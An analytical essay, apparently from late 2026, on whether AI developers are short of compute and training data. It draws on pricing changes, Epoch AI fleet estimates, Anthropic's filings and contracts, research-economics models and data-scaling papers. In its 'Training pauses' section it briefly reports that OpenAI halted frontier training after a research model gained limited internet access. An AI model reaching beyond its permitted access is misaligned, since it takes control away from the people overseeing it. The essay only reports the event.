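Safety is the main alternative to a compute shortage as an explanation for why a company withholds a model. In April Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organisations for reasons of both capacity and security, according to *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026). Later events suggest that security was the main reason. In September, after adding a great deal of compute, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to everyone but blocked some biology and cybersecurity uses, for which researchers had to apply. A compute shortage alone would not explain restrictions based on subject.

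OpenAI closed Sora for several reasons. The company told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products. Sora was also failing. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February.

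Sacra also estimates that Sora cost $15 million a day, at $1.30 and 40 minutes of chip time per ten-second clip. Those figures imply 11.5 million clips a day and about 320,000 chips running non-stop. The daily cost estimate is probably too high, at least for Sora's last months, because each of its roughly 5 million monthly users would have had to make more than two clips every day. Even a tenth of that output would have occupied 32,000 chips. The best evidence of a shortage is that OpenAI also closed the Sora API. With spare chips, it could have kept serving developers at a price above cost, although the staff who maintained the service may have been scarce too. Weeks later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" on projects that the company was not pursuing for lack of compute.

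### The price cuts of 2026

A company short of chips would normally raise prices, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both cut theirs in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, but left the price of Sol, the largest, unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to cheaper serving. Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and designed experiments that made text generation over 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) explains that some of the gain came from removing delays that left chips idle.

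If both gains applied to the whole cost, serving would cost about 70% of what it did before (0.80 ÷ 1.15). That is enough to explain Terra's price cut but far too little to explain Luna's, and OpenAI seems to have measured the gains on Sol, whose price did not fall. Luna may have had larger savings that OpenAI did not publish, but competition better explains the rest. OpenAI cut prices only three weeks after releasing the models, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that customers were switching to cheaper Chinese models.

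OpenAI must have expected to have enough chips for Luna, because an 80% price cut brings five times as much use if the elasticity of demand is 1. But a cheap small model can also relieve a shortage, because customers who move from Sol to Luna free chips. Large-model capacity seems to have stayed valuable, since OpenAI began charging double for a mode in which Sol answers up to 2.5 times as fast.

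Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September at a price per token 20% lower than Opus 5's. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Anthropic said lower prices and greater efficiency together would save about 40% on typical work. For a coding agent, the lower prices alone can account for that saving, for example in a step with a 100,000-token prompt, 95% of which the chips have already processed, and a 1,000-token answer.

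| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 reused tokens | 4.75 cents ($0.50 per million) | 1.90 cents ($0.20 per million) |
| 5,000 new tokens | 2.50 cents ($5 per million) | 2.00 cents ($4 per million) |
| 1,000 answer tokens | 2.50 cents ($25 per million) | 2.00 cents ($20 per million) |
| Total | 9.75 cents | 5.90 cents |

The bill falls by 39%, and about three quarters of the saving comes from reused text. Reuse depends mainly on memory, which has improved most in the newest chips, so cheaper serving could plausibly explain this part of the cut.

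Competition explains the timing better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of Opus 5.5, at half the price of the models they replaced (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race*). In August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's July price cut, Anthropic had dropped a planned 50% price rise for its mid-sized Sonnet 5 without explaining why, The Stack reported. On Vercel, a developer platform, open models handled over half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

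Chinese prices were rising instead. After DeepSeek's August increase, a million output tokens from its small V4-Flash model cost $1.32 at peak, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.20 for Luna. A worldwide chip surplus would probably have pushed both prices down, and it would have lowered chip rents, which kept rising into October. Spare capacity is an even less likely reason for Anthropic's price cut, because only eight days earlier it had reduced subscribers' weekly quotas from their summer level.

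## How AI developers divide, buy and give up computing power

Outsiders can judge how much compute a company saves by cutting its subscribers' quotas only if they know roughly how much compute it has. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity year by year, and it gave the figures in gigawatts instead of chips.

### Estimating one company's compute

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn these figures into chips. The basic formula is

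compute = total power ÷ power per chip × H100-equivalents per chip.

An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network but not the cooling, so a megawatt runs 688 of them. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so the same megawatt gives 1,211 H100-equivalents. Any estimate of computing power from megawatts depends heavily on the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips under long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had roughly the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If OpenAI's gigawatt figures include cooling, which Epoch AI considers 10% likely, the true number is roughly 10–40% lower.

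Spending gives a separate estimate:

compute = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760 hours).

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000. Spending figures cover a whole year in which the fleet was growing fast, so the estimate for December depends on a guess about how quickly spending rose.

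Anthropic has not published its computing capacity in gigawatts or chips. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As a rival, OpenAI had reason to understate that figure. However, Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's, which would imply about 730,000 H100-equivalents if both companies paid the same prices. Anthropic probably paid less, because more than half of its capacity may have been Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, so the memo's higher estimate seems more likely.

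When a laboratory belongs to a larger company, it is hard to tell how many of the parent's chips it uses. Half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, but that half also runs some of Google DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI judges that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

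| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo and Amazon's sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
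| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its two main sites |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't be confident which had more. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI laboratory, has the narrowest range because it owned most of its chips and SpaceX disclosed how many there were. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000. All the figures count chips that a developer could use, whether or not they were busy, so on their own they don't show how many were idle.

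### Research, training runs and customers

Research's share of OpenAI's compute fell to about half in 2025, whereas Anthropic has shifted its compute spending away from serving customers. Serving customers took at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Total spending rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, and at least $4.7 billion (71%) of the increase went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, on 2.3 times the spending.

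*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware found a smaller total compute bill, $8.95 billion, in the same filing, so Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs.

The accounts do not separate the long training runs that produce named models from researchers' other work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

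An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that peak speed, Anthropic's estimated fleet from December 2025 could do

1.19 million × 1,979 trillion × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.03 × 10^26 operations a day,

or two such training runs. Real training is much slower. It mostly uses 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is half as high, and a run that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak, inside the range that Nvidia's engineers consider healthy, reaches 20% of the 8-bit peak. The table shows how long 10^26 operations would take.

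| Share of 8-bit peak speed | Whole fleet (1.19 million) | Indiana campus only (470,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 days | 12.4 days |
| 20% | 2.5 days | 6.2 days |
| 35% | 1.4 days | 3.6 days |

At 20%, Epoch AI's range for the fleet's size gives 1.7 to 3.5 days. Ten models at the full 10^26 would need about 25 days of the fleet, or 7% of a year, and Anthropic had many more chips by the autumn. The word "most" allows for a few much larger runs, and the count presumably excludes failed attempts. Still, the result fits Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

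Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The disclosure could be self-serving, since a small training run suggests clever engineers. But it also weakens the case for regulating only the largest runs, a rule that would exempt much of Anthropic's own work. According to the same report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 operations since June and expected it to cover more Claude models.

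So named training runs are unlikely to push Anthropic to its compute limit, except when one needs a large connected block of chips for weeks. Experiments and Claude's work inside the company are more likely to, since together they take most of the compute and could easily use more. Customers compete with them mainly at busy hours. Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning* reports, from an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, that the company meets daily to divide compute among its uses. Such frequent meetings suggest that compute is scarce, though a well-run company might hold them anyway to manage a shared resource worth billions of dollars.

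### What Anthropic's purchases show

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from Epoch AI. Their revenue has grown faster. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, a pace of more than sixfold a year. Rising revenue per dollar of compute is expected when customers compete for limited capacity, but also when models become cheaper to serve.

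Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元* (2026). This spending rose about 78%, while revenue rose 47%.

About $5 billion of the bill was short-term compute, which Anthropic bought because demand exceeded what it had booked in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Those numbers therefore don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had bought more than it could sell. Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. If it costs twice as much, the $5 billion bought as much compute as $2.5 billion would under a long-term contract, and the quarter's compute was worth $7.4 billion at long-term prices. If the second quarter also included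 no short-term compute, the amount of compute grew by only 33%, less than Anthropic's revenue did.

The premium is the best evidence here of a shortage, because Anthropic's shadow price for compute must be at least as high as what it pays. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic also blamed short-term compute for most of its swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. This somewhat overstates the role of compute, since the quarter also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

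Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of money for compute. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's compute.

Anthropic's long-term commitments are much larger. Its S-1 of October 2026, the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public, described the main contracts but left the total blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and up to $750 billion with chip leases, while Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion by including deals whose size was estimated. In November Anthropic put its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, with a further $150–175 billion expected under deals that have no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's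 S-1* (2026). The table shows the largest contracts in the October filing, as Tom's Hardware summarised them.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's AI chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
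| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale misses its targets or seriously breaches the contract |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Mostly if Lambda fails to secure a building or deliver on time |

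These totals are weaker evidence of a current shortage than the $5 billion, because they mostly reflect what Anthropic expects to need in 2028 and later. Hindustan Times reports that about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. That is 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized spending, well short of the fourfold growth of recent years, so Anthropic will probably keep buying at short notice if demand continues to rise.

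The commitments could also leave Anthropic with spare compute. It must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the compute, while most of its customers pay for what they use and can stop with little or no notice. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the question of whether demand for its products is nearing saturation. Amodei has warned that buying too much compute could overstretch the company, according to *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

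Anthropic's lease with SpaceX will be the contract to watch. It should cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Anthropic expects to reach full capacity in December 2026. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Notice from Anthropic would probably mean it has found cheaper capacity or needs less, while notice from SpaceX would probably mean it wants the chips back or has found a tenant who will pay more.

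### Why SpaceX had a data centre to rent out

When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it told investors that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its tenants, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Constantin reports instead that SpaceX leased the site because it was hard to use with its other data centres. The other two campuses were more than 10 miles away, the network at Colossus 1 was ageing, and the site mixed two generations of chips.

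The mixture matters because the chips in a large training run usually work in step. Each processes its own share of the data, then they all combine their results before the next step begins. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, with a combined arithmetic capacity equal to 276,000 H100s. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the Blackwell chips finish early and wait, so the site performs like 230,000 H100s and loses a sixth of its capacity. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this makes the software more complicated and doesn't speed up a slow link between sites.

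These problems largely don't matter for answering users' requests, because each request needs only a small group of chips. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. SpaceX had far fewer, so its best use for Colossus 1 was training, for which the site was poorly suited. The same chips therefore had a low shadow price at SpaceX and a very high one at Anthropic. Both accounts of the deal can be true. SpaceX had enough compute without Colossus 1 partly because the site had been adding less than its chip count suggested.

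SpaceX also gave up less computing power than it seems, because it was building more at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's laboratory had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, after the lease, up from about 600,000 in December 2025.

Google's lease from SpaceX is more surprising, because Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The rent works out to

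$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour.

Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 under long cloud contracts signed in late 2025. Google's price is higher partly because rents have risen generally and partly because it was for a very large block of chips available almost at once. Google would have little reason to pay three times as much if it had such a block to spare, although it may have been reluctant to take chips from cloud customers with contracts.

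### Does compute limit research?

A full queue of experiments does not show whether a laboratory has spare compute. Researchers do not pay for the compute they request, so they have reason to propose any experiment that might teach them something. Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, ranked by value, and enough chips to run 20 of them this week. If it doubles its chips, it runs 40, and 60 are still waiting. The least valuable experiment it runs is now worth less than before, perhaps far less, but the queue is still long. AI agents that can propose and code experiments will make the queue longer.

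Economists ask instead how well researchers could make up for missing compute by thinking harder. Their usual model combines research compute *K* and research labour *L*, which may be the work of people or of AI systems, into research output *R*:

*R* = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Both weights are set to one half only for simplicity. When σ is close to 0, more of one input is nearly useless without more of the other. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. The table starts from one unit of each input and holds compute fixed.

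| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. At 1 or above there is no such limit, and a laboratory whose AI systems did all its research could keep speeding up without new chips.

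In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used measures of wages and research compute to make what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI developers. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, but they estimate σ at about 0 in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

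The same records can support both answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over several years wages rise fourfold relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher rises 16-fold. Companies seem to have replaced labour with compute very readily, and σ = ln 16 ÷ ln 4 = 2. Now suppose that a useful experiment also needs 16 times as much compute as it used to, because the models it tests have grown. An experiment then costs four times as much relative to wages, but each researcher still runs the same number, so σ = 0.

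The choice between the baseline model and the alternative therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small AI models. The baseline is the better guide if a trick that works on a small AI model usually works on a large one, and the alternative is better if many ideas fail only at full scale. The small training runs that Kaplan disclosed are mild evidence for the first view, since a frontier experiment takes less compute if the frontier model does. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, and their result moves from one extreme to the other when the specification changes, so it is weak evidence either way.

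Later papers have mostly refined the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, any of which could hold back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) from 0 to 1, but it applies to substitution between different research tasks, and its author states that the model leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training. This σ therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

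Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that help from AI explained much of the change. But Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, and more experiments may also have contributed, so the speed-up doesn't settle whether labour can make up for compute.

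*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute. Gains of that size are too small to show which theory is right. In the formula above, making all research labour 1.6 times as productive raises output by 23% if σ is 0.5 and by 28% if σ is 2. The difference becomes large only when AI multiplies research labour many times while compute stays roughly fixed, and no developer has yet been in that position.

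### Training pauses

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Such a pause should free chips, and outsiders might in principle see them being used elsewhere.

The amount of compute freed depends on how much work stopped. Final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, and research takes half of the total. If the pause covered only those runs, it freed about 5% of OpenAI's fleet, or 87,000 H100-equivalents for 11 days on the December 2025 estimate. That is a smaller share than the 18% that DeepSeek's servers had free on an average day in early 2025. If all research had stopped, the figure would have been closer to 870,000. The true figure is probably in between, because evaluation and much late-stage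 research on the strongest models also stopped.

Chip rents don't suggest that the pause released chips onto the rental market. The index of completed H100 rentals rose over the 30 days to 16 October, which include the whole pause. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI pays for most of its compute under long contracts and had other experiments waiting, so finding a tenant for 11 days would hardly have been worth the trouble. OpenAI also launched the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days into the pause, but companies plan such launches well in advance, so the pause probably didn't prompt it. The pause probably did free chips for a few days, and OpenAI's own researchers most likely used them.

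Anthropic's pause will be even harder to see. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The delay is probably real, because the S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But if the next model needs roughly 10^26 operations, postponing it frees only as much computing as the whole fleet does in a few days, spread over at least six weeks.

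## Whether training data is running short

A delayed training run frees chips, but it frees no data, because training never uses data up. Data therefore has no utilisation rate. The nearest equivalent is

share used = distinct tokens in the training set ÷ distinct tokens available to the developer.

Different developers' shares of the available text can add up to far more than 100%, since they can all train on the same web pages. The total amount of available text is also much harder to estimate than a stock of chips. A million tokens of textbooks are usually better training material than a million tokens of comment threads, so estimators have to decide which text to count. Developers also can't get some text because it is in private messages, behind logins, or in books whose owners refuse to license them.

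### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate both parts of this fraction. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports Villalobos and colleagues' early forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues later revised their paper with 2024 figures and estimated that all public text written by people would run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

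The revised estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

All three inputs are uncertain, and simulations that vary them give a median of 510 trillion tokens. A separate estimate, based on the number of internet users and how much they post, gives 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including the parts that search engines don't reach. The table compares these stocks with a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest in 2024.

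| Stock | Trillions of tokens (95% range) | Share that a 10-trillion-token dataset uses |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 (100–260) | 8% (4–10%) |
| Indexed web | 510 (130–2,100) | 2% (0.5–8%) |
| Indexed web after quality filters that keep 10–40% | 51–204 | 5–20% |
| Whole web | 3,100 (1,900–5,200) | 0.3% (0.2–0.5%) |

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable part of the indexed web, then multiplied it by up to five because developers can train on the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in ln 40 ÷ ln 2.4 = 4.2 years, which puts the forecast at 2028.

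The date depends much more on whether datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year than on the size of the stock. The top of the range for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but at that rate datasets grow 16-fold in about three years. If they had grown only 1.5-fold a year after 2024, they would not reach 400 trillion tokens until 2033.

Growth since 2024 is hard to establish, because the leading developers rarely publish the size of their datasets. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations gives a rough handle on it. In the formula that Villalobos and colleagues use, a developer who divides compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text uses

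tokens = √(20/6 × operations),

or about 18 trillion tokens for 10^26 operations. That is under 5% of the effective stock, and well below the 58 trillion that the old trend implies for 2026.

The formula assumes that every weight is used for every token, but many newer models use only some of their weights. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. At six operations per weight, 10^26 operations would be enough to train such a model on 520 trillion tokens, more than the median estimate for the whole indexed web. A sensible developer would use the compute to train a larger model instead, and some of the 10^26 operations probably go to later stages of training. But the disclosure is compatible with almost any share of the stock, from a few per cent to all of it.

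In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting repetition and a moderate contribution from images, video and audio, which would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations. It expected power to limit runs first, at around 2 × 10^29 operations, followed by the supply of chips. Data would limit runs before power did only near the low end of the data estimate.

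Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, writing that "data, not compute, is the bottleneck". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they accept that raw text is abundant. They think there is a shortage of text that survives strict quality filters, and of specialised material such as mathematics, code, and writing in languages with few speakers. Muennighoff and colleagues note, for example, that about 100 million tokens is a realistic limit for filtered text in Basque or Punjabi, one hundred-thousandth the size of a large English dataset.

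### What another pass is worth

When fresh text runs out, a developer can train on the old text again. How much this helps shows up in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The standard formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *E* is the part that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little data.

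The formula treats every token as new. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some of them on the same text many times over, and replaced *D* with an effective number of tokens,

*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R\** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**)).

*U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *R\** sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the experiments put it at about 15. Four passes mean three repeats, so

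*D′* = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] = *U* × (1 + 15 × 0.181) = 3.72*U*.

Four passes over a dataset are worth as much as 3.72 datasets of fresh text, or 93% of the value of four. The effect on the loss is smaller. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a later paper, gives lower estimates of *R\**, at 4.4 for ordinary models and about 6.9 for sparse models, which train with half of their weights switched off. The table shows the value of repeated passes, in multiples of the original dataset, under the earlier and later estimates for ordinary models.

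| Passes | *R\** = 15 | *R\** = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 3.17 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 10.48 | 5.25 |
| No limit | 16.00 | 5.40 |

The two estimates differ modestly at four passes and by a factor of two at sixteen. In the second column, further repetition adds almost nothing after the eighth pass.

In this formula an extra pass can become worthless but can never do harm. In practice it can, because a model starts to memorise its training text instead of learning from it. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion weights and found that the harm was worse for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the loss,

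penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *P* is another fitted constant. They then tested the advice that each formula gives. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues recommended 950 million weights and seven passes, and theirs recommended 2.2 billion weights and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is still choosing between, so lower is better.) A stronger setting for weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small, removed about 70% of the penalty.

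It is unclear whether the penalty for repeating data matters to frontier developers. That 2.2-billion-weight model had 4.4 weights for every distinct token, while a model with a trillion weights and a 15-trillion-token dataset has about 0.07. If the formula holds so far beyond the experiments, the penalty per pass would be more than 60 times smaller, and large developers could repeat their data more often than the results from small models suggest.

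A developer that trains on its data three or four times is not necessarily short of it. Villalobos and colleagues give one to four passes as typical. Repetition at that level has almost no side effects, and it saves collecting, cleaning and licensing new text. Sixteen passes would be a much better sign of shortage, because few developers would accept such poor returns if fresh text were available.

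Developers can also stretch their data without repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to half of a language model's training text could be Python code without hurting its performance on ordinary language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes over it gives eight times as many training tokens. Diffusion models, which fill in hidden words throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right, may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the repeated-data formula to these models and finds that they outperform left-to-right models when data is short.

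### Text that models write

Models now write far more text than people can supply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 49 trillion tokens a year. Google's token counts for May 2026 imply roughly 130 million answer tokens a second, or 4 quadrillion a year, which is about eight times the median estimate of the indexed web's size.

Generating text with a model is also cheap. At the list price of OpenAI's small Luna model, $1.20 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $1.2 million. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people, typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would write 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Luna could write as much for a little over $100 million.

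Developers can already get enough bulk text, but its quality is a problem. Models that train on their own output for several generations can drift towards repetitive and unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Machine-written data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, a system that proves geometry theorems, learned only from synthetic problems.

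A developer that trains on a lot of synthetic text may be short of human text, or may find that worked solutions it can check are better training material than anything on the web. Outsiders can't easily tell which. Either way, generating synthetic text uses chips, so demand for data becomes demand for chips. Ten trillion tokens from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at its list price of $20 per million, would cost $200 million. That is a lot for a dataset but only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

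### Licences and closed websites

Developers have been signing deals for text since at least 2024. Reuters reported that year that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and the Wall Street Journal valued a five-year agreement between OpenAI and News Corp at more than $250 million. The Journal also reported that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year.

The largest payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers to settle a lawsuit. It comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The table compares that price with two others. The figures in the second and third rows are rough because they depend on assumptions about book length and writing speed.

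| Text | Assumption | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written by OpenAI's Luna | List price | 1.20 |
| Books in Anthropic's settlement | 100,000 tokens a book | 30,000 |
| Written by a hired expert | $85 an hour, 1,000 words an hour | 64,000 |

The $30,000 comes from a settlement that compensated authors for piracy, so it isn't the going rate for books. The judge had already ruled in June that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, so the lawful cost was closer to the price of a second-hand paperback plus scanning. The 500,000 books also contain only about 50 billion tokens, half a per cent of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Companies pay such sums for good writing and to avoid being sued, not to make a dataset larger.

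The news deals partly reflect a growing demand for current articles that AI products can use in their answers. Amazon's agreement covers training, but it also lets products such as the Alexa voice assistant show summaries and excerpts of Times articles. An assistant needs new articles to answer questions about current events, however much old text its developer has. The Reddit deal is better evidence of demand for training text, because Reddit's conversations are hard to replace, but $60 million a year is a small sum for Google.

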